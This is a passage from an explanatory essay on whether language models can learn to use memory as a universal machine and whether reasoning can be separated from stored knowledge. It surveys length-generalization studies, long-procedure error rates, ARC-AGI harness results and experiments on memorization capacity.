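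This description is accurate, but it doesn't refute the proof. Schuurmans claimed only that a language model with enough memory is a universal machine, and a universal machine carries out rules that someone else supplies. The complaint does limit what anyone can infer from the proof about intelligence. A language model can serve as the finite control, but so can Minsky's 163-bit table, and the proof gives no reason to prefer the language model for a machine that thinks.

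Later work also supports the complaint. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with Llama 4, whose weights are public. They switched models because Google had withdrawn the Gemini model they used before and nobody else could check the result. A new version of the lag system needed 1,857 rules. An automated search repeatedly revised the prompt in response to the rules the model still got wrong, until the model applied all of them correctly.

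They then tried untrained networks with random weights. A random network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained two small helper networks, one to translate each symbol into an input for the random network and the other to translate its output back. The random network never changed. They tested three types of network with 30 random starting points each. When the vectors had 64 numbers, every run ended with all 1,857 rules correct.

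The rules may have come from the helpers here, as they came from the prompt for Llama. A translation table with 250 entries of 64 numbers contains 16,000 numbers, while a list of the outputs of all 1,857 rules takes only about 15,000 bits, so the helpers had more than enough capacity to encode the rules during training. The result still shows that a network can be a universal control without any knowledge of language or anything else.

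Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a language model's *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants, but does not make the model universal. This fits with Kolmogorov complexity, in which the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of universal machine. Training replaces a machine on which nearly every useful program is long and obscure with one on which an English sentence may be enough. The program can be this short because the weights already contain most of what the task requires. Altman's very small model could hold less of this in its weights, so more of the program would have to be in its context.

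Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that the failures experiments have found in language models on various planning and reasoning tasks cannot come from an inherent computational limit, because some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. This is correct if memory and time are unlimited, but the same argument applies to a random network and to a 4-gram table, which nobody expects to reason well. The required prompt might have to contain the complete solution method, and the model might take longer than the age of the universe to carry it out. The researchers accept that complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice.

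None of these proofs shows that training would find the weights or prompts the proof requires. Schuurmans and colleagues criticize the earlier work on recurrent networks and transformers for this, since its proofs establish that suitable weights exist but don't address whether a network could learn them from data. Their own experiments avoid the problem for weights by using a model that Google had already trained, but people who knew every rule in advance still had to engineer the prompts. A learner that starts with nearly empty memory has to work out the rules from examples and then apply them correctly to inputs longer than any it has seen.

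## Whether a network can learn to use its memory

Researchers usually test whether a network has learned a rule from examples by measuring its *length generalization*, its accuracy on inputs longer than any in training. A network can do well on short inputs by memorizing them or by learning a rule that works only at those lengths. If it has learned to use its memory as a Turing machine uses its tape, it should also do well on much longer inputs, as long as the memory has room.

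### The first neural Turing machines

In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka connected a neural network to a separate memory and trained the whole system from examples. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), the network, called the controller, handles input and output and sends instructions to the memory, a table with N rows of M numbers each.

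Training changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. This works only if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, and a head that must be on either row 5 or row 6 does not allow that. The network therefore reads every row at once and takes a weighted average. If row 5 holds a 1 and makes up 0.9 of the average, and row 6 holds a 0 and makes up 0.1, the network reads 0.9.

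In one task the network was trained to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit patterns. It could then copy sequences of 30 or 50 patterns with only a few errors. In a sequence of 120 it repeated one pattern, so every later pattern came one place late. An LSTM, a common recurrent network without a separate memory, did much worse on long sequences.

*Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016) used the original design with 128 rows of memory and again trained it on sequences of up to 20 patterns. The trained network copied sequences of up to 120 patterns with at most one wrong bit. The design could therefore support an accurate copying rule, but training did not always produce one.

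### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested length generalization on a much larger scale, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. *Regular* problems need only a finite control. *Context-free* problems also need a stack, and *context-sensitive* ones need a tape about as long as the input.

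All the networks trained on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and then faced sequences of 41 to 500. Three kinds had no separate memory: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer. The other two were recurrent networks with a stack or a tape, each large enough never to fill up. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct output symbols:

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
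|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | control only | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | stack | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | tape | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | tape | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | tape | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | tape, or counters | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |
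| Tasks out of 15 with at least 90 | | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

Guessing scores 50 per cent on all these tasks except sorting, where it scores 20. The results mostly follow the theory. A stack returns symbols in reverse order, so it helps with reversing a string but not with writing one twice. LSTMs can count, which is enough for sorting.

Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the networks. On bracketed arithmetic, the network with a stack stored its latest result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed, as a hand-written program would. This is good evidence that a network can learn a real procedure for using memory.

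Each score is the best of at least ten training runs, so it shows what a network can learn but gives little evidence of how often training succeeds. The tape network's designers also helped it by letting the head jump by exactly the length of the input. No network learned to multiply. The usual method takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers, but these networks get only about one step per symbol.

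Transformers failed even at some tasks that need no memory beyond a finite control. They label each token with its position, and positions above 40 never occurred in training. On string reversal, the first layer's activity resembled that seen in training at length 50 but was completely different at length 150. More data and larger transformers did not help. However, the transformers had to answer without feeding their own output back in, so the study did not test written-out reasoning. Other researchers have since got transformers to handle longer inputs by training them to write out their steps, much as a Turing machine writes on its tape.

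### Reading a position or finding a match

He and Wu, whose control moves clocks without reading their values, propose a general explanation for these failures, based on what a learner reads when it chooses its next action. A *coordinate* is a position, a count or a time, and it takes new values as the input grows. A *coincidence* is whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers however long the input is.

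Suppose a learner has to reverse strings. It could store each symbol under its position and look up the positions in descending order. After training on up to 40 symbols, it would have no experience of position 41. It could instead move a clock forward for each symbol it reads, and backward as it answers, each time retrieving what it recorded when the clock last showed its present value. For the string 110, the second method works like this:

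| Step | Symbol read | Clock | Symbol retrieved | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | | |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | | |
| 4 | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clock's values get larger with longer strings, but they are not inputs to the control. The control's next action depends only on whether it is reading or answering, the symbol it is reading, and the symbol it has retrieved. He and Wu count eight combinations of these. All eight occur with strings of up to two symbols, so a string of 500 symbols produces no new ones.

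One part of their theorem applies to any learner that reads a coordinate while it answers. For any training length, there is another learner that behaves identically on every training example but differently on some longer input. The proof constructs this second learner by changing the first one's answers only where the coordinate has a value that never occurred in training. Because the two learners agree on every training example, the examples do not determine which one training will produce.

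If a learner reads only coincidences, symbols from a finite list, and a finite internal state, a finite amount of experience is enough to fix its rule. Such a learner can meet only finitely many situations, with finitely many possible actions in each, so the number of possible rules is also finite. For example, eight situations with two actions each give 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Every wrong rule makes its first mistake at some input length. Let N be the longest of these lengths. A learner that is correct on all inputs up to length N cannot have any of the wrong rules, so it is correct on every input its memory can hold.

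The philosopher Saul Kripke described a rule called "quus" that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has added only numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus. By this theorem, a learner that cannot read the size of the numbers will eventually meet an example that rules out each such alternative.

The required example length, N, can be very large. A control with spare states can use them to count input symbols and change its answers once the count passes some limit. If the correct procedure needs k states and the control has K, then N is at least K/k, rounded down, minus 1. With k = 2 and K = 2,000, examples of up to 998 symbols may not be enough. This is one of the better arguments for a small control, because a large one has more ways to fit short examples with a rule that fails on longer ones.

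The theorem says nothing about whether training will find a correct rule in the first place, so He and Wu tested that by experiment.

### Five symbols and a million

He and Wu designed the memory by hand, and only the controller learned. They supplied the clocks, the search for matching records, the rule that the most recent match is used, and the restriction that the controller never receives a clock's value. The controller, a network of 256 units, was trained on inputs and correct outputs. It had to learn when to move each of three clocks, what to record and what to answer.

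The controller was trained three times on each of the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, and 30 of the 45 runs learned the task at the training lengths of 1 to 40. On lengths 41 to 500, 27 of those 30 runs were at least 99 per cent correct. Under the same conditions, 12 of the 19 successful LSTM runs generalized this well, and none of the 19 successful transformer runs did. On the reversal task, a clock moved forward during the input and back during the answer, as in the table above, though nobody had shown the controller this procedure.

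To test short training, He and Wu trained controllers on strings of at most five symbols. They then replaced the clocks with larger ones, made of rings with 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions. Such a clock has 1,062,347 distinct readings but needs only 83 units, although the records take up far more space. All three controllers reversed a string of a million symbols without error. He and Wu tested each controller on only one string of that length, but that string required a million separate answers.

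Larger clocks extend the skill exactly as far as the theory predicts. When a string of n symbols is longer than the number of readings L, later answers retrieve the wrong symbols, which are right half the time by chance. The expected accuracy is

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With 60 readings and 120 symbols, the formula gives (60 + 30)/120 = 75 per cent. The measured scores differed from the formula by an average of 0.27 percentage points. When a network has learned a procedure this well, the only remaining step is to add memory.

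Most tasks required more experience than reversal did. One correct procedure for binary addition meets all its situations by length 9, but controllers trained on up to 10 symbols got none of 256 sums of 100-bit numbers right. They had learned something like quus, a function that matches addition on small numbers but not on large ones. Controllers trained on up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2 per cent of the sums right. Across all tasks, 18 runs trained on at most three or five symbols and could have met every situation, but only five of those runs generalized.

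The hand-built memory was essential. When He and Wu let the clocks return a weighted average of near matches, as neural Turing machines do, all 15 runs learned the training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy on the tasks that depend on stored records fell to between 48 and 71 per cent. Giving the controller a step counter did not always do harm. On reversal the controller did not use the counter and stayed perfect, but on simple modular arithmetic it used the counter and its accuracy fell to between 29 and 67 per cent.

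Someone also had to choose the right amount of memory. He and Wu's procedure for sorting five kinds of symbol uses four clocks, and no run with fewer clocks learned even the training lengths. With four clocks, one run in three sorted perfectly. He and Wu wrote a controller by hand that solves bracketed arithmetic with a single clock, but no trained controller found this solution. The trained controllers averaged 27 per cent, compared with 96 for the best network with a stack. Training can therefore fail to find a small procedure that exists, even with a memory designed for the purpose.

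Transformers can also handle longer inputs than they were trained on if their designers change how the models locate earlier tokens. According to He and Wu, one transformer copied strings 20 times longer than its training strings by looking for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens. Another, which labelled each position by its place on rings of 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, copied up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four numbers. In both cases, the designers or the training replaced unfamiliar positions with patterns that repeat.

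### When errors add up

A control that follows the right procedure can still make occasional mistakes, and a long procedure gives it many chances. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the control has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 steps, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing a million steps, the control can fail on only about one step in 100 million.

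Digital machines largely avoid accumulating small errors because each step restores an exact symbol. The clocks that He and Wu ran on noisy simulated neurons demonstrated the effect. When each ring had a fixed set of resting places, activity that drifted slightly moved back to the nearest one, and the clocks made no errors in 32,000 steps. Without resting places, they slipped in 12 per cent of steps at the same noise level. The problem was milder in the networks tested by Delétang and colleagues, where accumulated numerical inaccuracies sometimes made accuracy decline slightly on longer inputs.

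A language model that writes out its steps also restores exact symbols, because each token comes from a fixed list. But if it writes the wrong token, the mistake stays in the text and later steps build on it.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With d disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves. Models that reasoned before answering did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help much.

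Much of a sharp fall can come from the formula alone. Here is how often a model would finish if it made a mistake on one move in a thousand:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. But the formula does not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

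Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the language model Claude Opus. He objected that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi uses up the permitted output, and that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. When the prompt asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. A program states the procedure compactly and leaves an ordinary computer to execute it without mistakes. The result is therefore good evidence that the models knew the procedure, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out themselves.

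Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible river puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers, so the criticism of those puzzles was correct. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so models of that time did have difficulty with long execution.

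A model's errors aren't independent of one another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so that only execution could fail. Larger models completed many more steps, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single step. The models also made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes. Making them larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer did. Using a growing context as working memory can therefore make the control less reliable as well as more capable.

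### A million steps, and very long inputs

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received only the current position, the previous move and the procedure, and had to produce a single move. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which tended to be unreliable, and kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of any other. It completed all the moves correctly.

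If every answer is wrong with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, a wrong answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.1 per cent and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. Voting takes only a little over three calls per move. But it fails if the model reliably gives the same wrong answer in some situation, because extra votes then repeat the mistake.

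The experiment is strong evidence that an unreliable control can carry out a very long procedure. It uses the same arrangement as Turing's worker who forgets everything between steps and relies on a note. But people chose how to divide the task and wrote the procedure into every prompt, so the model did not learn how to use its memory. Many tasks also have no obvious division into a million small steps that anyone can state in advance.

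In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model decide more of how to divide the input. They store a long input in a Python session, outside the context window. The model writes code to search the input and cut it into pieces, and can call itself to answer a question about a piece. Each call returns a short answer, which the calling model combines with others. For example, to compare every contract in a large archive, it could summarize each contract in a separate call and then compare the summaries. The system handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the context window.

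Python already makes such a system universal, so the important point is that the model can decide what to look up and what to keep. A poor decision can still ruin the result, since a summary may leave out a detail that only matters later.

### What GPT-6 Astra gains from keeping its reasoning

These choices about memory are especially visible in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A *harness*, the software between the model and the game, passes on the moves and determines which parts of its earlier work the model can still see.

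ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. With the standard one, the model has to decide what to preserve in visible notes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of just cutting them off. The table shows scores and total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, at some of the model's settings for how much to reason:

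| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| high | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

Astra's best scores are therefore 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning set to "none" beats the standard harness at the maximum setting by 34 points. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between the two models.

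OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how a harness can limit a model's performance. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

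The size of the context window can't explain this improvement. OpenAI set its own limit at 175,000 tokens, which it says is similar to 175,000 characters here because nearly all the text is game grids, with about one token per character. With roughly the same capacity, the model did almost three times as well when its memory held more useful contents. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. Both comparisons are evidence against the idea that a larger memory is enough by itself.

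Neither comparison shows how much each change contributed, because the harnesses differ in two ways. The gap may also exaggerate how badly a model manages its own notes. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view, so removing it puts them in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained to work from notes might lose much less. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where it must decide what to remember. That is the more direct test of whether a model has learned to manage its working memory, and Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is a large but incomplete success.

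Other companies report similar effects. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements.

Astra's notes are evidence of skilled memory use. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

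With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The median comes from tests of about 500 members of the public, who had no scratchpad. Astra learned each game from experience by keeping information in its context while its weights stayed fixed, much as in Altman's picture. But the games are small and deterministic, each has a definite goal, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Astra's weights also already held everything it had learned in training, so its success does not show that a small control could do the same.

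## Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge

Karpathy thinks a model far smaller than today's best could still reason well if it kept the methods of thought and looked up most facts. He described this "cognitive core" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy says that training on internet text fills a network with knowledge and, separately, produces small internal algorithms, such as those that let a model learn from examples in its context. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects does harm. Agents, which are models that act through tools, do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet, and he thinks they might do better if they had less knowledge to rely on. A language model can memorize a string of random numbers after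 one or two passes, but people can't recite one after a single reading, so they have to look for patterns.

Karpathy said the best models had about a trillion parameters, and he attributed much of this size to the training data. A random document from a training set is usually junk, such as a list of stock prices, and compressing so many of these documents takes a very large network. He called most of this compression "memory work instead of cognitive work". He expects about a billion parameters to be enough with a cleaner training set, which an intelligent model would help to select. Such a model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

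Looked-up facts are well placed in the context because a model keeps far more detail about text there than about text from its training. Patel compared the two for Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token, while each token in its context takes up 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy describes the weights as a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context as working memory. A model therefore answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

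Patel thought a billion parameters sounded like too many. A model with 20 billion parameters already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he estimated had more than a trillion. If that trend continued for ten years, the core might need only millions or tens of millions. Karpathy had no firm argument for his figure of a billion. He said it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", but allowed that the core might get a little smaller.

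He argued that some knowledge should stay, because a model that has to look everything up can't reason internally. The core would therefore need a basic curriculum, but no esoteric facts. This is a substantial concession, because the size of the core then depends on how much a mind must know before it can think well.

### The case for a large body of knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program must know a great deal to perform a complex task well. Their "knowledge principle" holds that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific facts, concepts, methods, models and rules of thumb it can apply. A program without such knowledge has to search through possibilities, which soon become too numerous to manage.

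Their evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, recommended treatments for bacterial infections using several hundred medical rules and a simple procedure for chaining them together. Its developers later removed the medical rules and named the remaining procedure EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". EMYCIN could not diagnose anything until someone gave it rules for another subject, such as lung disease.

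EMYCIN is close to a small control with an empty memory, and Lenat and Feigenbaum did not object to a small control as such. Their argument is a problem for Karpathy because they held that an intelligent agent in an unexpected situation falls back on more general knowledge, or finds an analogy with something that seems unrelated. A doctor who has never thought about plumbing is unlikely to look up pumps and valves to understand a heart. Lenat and Feigenbaum also held that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a system that knows little will learn slowly.

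From 1984 Lenat led Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements. It continued for decades without producing general intelligence. This is good evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence that knowledge is unnecessary, since language models succeeded by acquiring far more of it.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a similar case about neural networks. People learn a way of reasoning from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after using it many times. If the same is true of a network, the skill may depend on those examples and be lost if they are removed. Goedecke also cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that larger models form better abstractions. A question about dogs may activate only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also has recognisable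 patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts, and these don't fit in a small network, a small core can't reason well however much it looks up.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning and recall overlap. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models recall more facts from their own weights if they first write out some reasoning, and that further training strengthens the effect. This reasoning can be anything that helps the model recall the fact, not just logical deduction, much as a person might recall a name by going through the alphabet. Part of what looks like reasoning in a model may therefore be a way of retrieving facts from memory.

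Evidence about small models can bear on three separate questions: whether a small model can carry out the procedures of thought, whether people could train it without a large model to learn from, and whether it does as well as a large model with the same tools. A small model might carry out the procedures perfectly after learning them from a large one, and still do worse than the large one when both can search the web.

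### How much a parameter can store

If parameters mostly hold facts, it should be possible to measure how many they hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random strings, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. If a model gives a string probability p, we can use the model to encode the string in −log₂ p bits. If a random string contains 704 bits and the trained model can encode it in 100, the model has stored 604 bits of it. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over all the strings, then increased the number of strings until the total stopped growing.

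The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the networks used little of the extra precision. Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in networks memorizing random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found up to 2 bits per parameter in small sets of weights added to a trained model, and treats this as a lower bound.

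At 3.6 bits per parameter, Karpathy's billion-parameter core could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is 3.6 times what Landauer thought an adult remembers, and about a third of Smith's higher estimate. Such a core could store a lot of knowledge as well as some algorithms, so its success would not show that intelligence needs little knowledge. A core of ten million parameters, as Patel suggested, would be a much stricter test, because it could hold only about 4.5 megabytes.

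Morris and colleagues also found some support for Karpathy's view that a poor memory forces a learner to find patterns. On real text, their models memorized passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to replace them with general patterns. But a model can run out of capacity either because it is small or because it is trained on a lot of data. At the measured rate, a model with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, and one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even a model with a trillion parameters could store only about a fifteenth of that text, so it would also have to find patterns.

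The comparison with people does not favour a small network either, since a model can remember little without being small. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an online essay, notes that people forget far more than language models do, although a rough estimate gives the brain 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The essay proposes networks of many trillions of parameters that train briefly on small, varied, carefully filtered datasets, with settings that discourage memorization. This is speculation that nobody has tested at that scale.

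### Capability per parameter

Patel's expectation of a much smaller core rests on how quickly small models have improved. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a measure of this improvement. It defines a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the 2024 paper fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months.

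At that rate, a model released a year later could match a given score with a twelfth of the parameters. Shrinking from a trillion parameters to a billion would take about 33 months, and shrinking to a million would take another 33. The trend has to stop somewhere, but the fit doesn't show where. The fit also measures density only relative to a reference model and on widely used benchmarks, some of which test knowledge and reasoning together.

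Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked whether the trend applies to facts. He argues that better training can fit a procedure into fewer parameters but can't compress an arbitrary fact this way. If someone knows only that an institution was founded between about 1500 and 2025, recording the exact year takes about 9 bits, and no method will derive it. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and discarded those that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

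Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which could be chance. The densing law would predict 1.29 points. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, published this as a single-author preprint, but the result agrees with the storage measurements. It supports half of Karpathy's case, that knowledge takes up parameters that better methods can't free. Li doesn't measure the other half, that reasoning keeps getting more compact, and relies on the earlier work on density for it.

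Other studies have compared knowledge and reasoning across model sizes. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) separates the answer a model retrieves at once from the changes that further reasoning makes to it. Reasoning improved mainly between about 1 and 8 billion parameters, largely because the bigger models were less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Above about 8 billion, reasoning improved little, while knowledge kept growing. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found that knowledge rises with size more reliably than reasoning does, and that a model's family can matter as much as its size.

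These findings favour a core of several billion parameters over one of a few million. An important limit is that scores on a benchmark of short problems may stop improving because the problems are too easy to separate good reasoners from better ones. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that size changes how models represent their reasoning as well as how much they know, and that making a model nine times larger has very different effects in different subjects.

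### Removing what a model has memorized

A more direct test is to remove memorized material from a model and see what it can still do. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, done at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. The researchers mainly tested OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

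To find the relevant weights without listing everything the model had memorized, they measured *curvature*, which is how sharply the model's error grows when its weights change in a certain direction. If many kinds of text depend on the same mechanism, disturbing it raises the error on almost all text, so its average curvature is high. A memorized passage depends on directions that matter a lot for that passage but very little for anything else, so their curvature is close to zero when averaged over 20 million tokens of ordinary text.

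Merullo and colleagues divided the weights in three of the model's layers into components, ranked these by average curvature, and removed the flattest. They kept enough components to preserve 60 per cent of the total curvature. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4 per cent. On historical quotations, which played no part in choosing the edit, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. These are the ranges for different kinds of task:

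| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The first three rows are roughly what Karpathy would hope for. Logic and the ability to use a text in the context remained, while recall got worse. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly declined, but accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78 per cent.

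Arithmetic fits his division less well. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorized sums or a precise mechanism that only arithmetic uses, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. A calculator would fix this fault, but other skills that look like general procedures might also depend on specialised weights.

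The experiment is good evidence that some reasoning doesn't depend on word-for-word memory. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning can work without knowledge, because the edited model still recalled at least 74 per cent as many facts as before. The edit also didn't make the model smaller, since the changed layers kept their size. And because Merullo and colleagues edited a trained model, their result can't rule out Goedecke's suggestion that a network has to learn from many examples first. A network might need word-for-word memories while it learns to reason, even if they can be removed afterwards.

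### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which attracted attention that year by solving abstract puzzles with 7 million parameters, far fewer than the billion in Karpathy's core. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These puzzles are static, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

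The network gets by with few parameters because it uses them repeatedly. It starts with the question x, a provisional answer y and a set of internal notes z. Then it alternates between two kinds of update:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated several times

y ← f(y, z)

It can go through this cycle up to 16 times and correct its earlier mistakes. It is a small finite control with a working memory. At the measured storage rate, its weights could hold only about 3 megabytes.

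However, the network learns a new rule by training on the examples, whereas a person would work it out by reading them. Its training data includes the test puzzles' example pairs, in many rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, and each puzzle has its own learned label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the correct label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. About 11 points of the score came from solving up to a thousand altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote. The network reached most of its final accuracy after the first cycle of updates, so running it repeatedly during the test mattered less than its design suggests.

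ARC Prize had reached similar conclusions in August 2025 about an earlier network with 27 million parameters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The network has a fast and a slow part, a design based on the brain, but an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well. When ARC Prize trained the network only on the example pairs of the test puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent after full training. Most of its skill therefore came from practising on the test puzzles' own examples, with little transfer from other puzzles.

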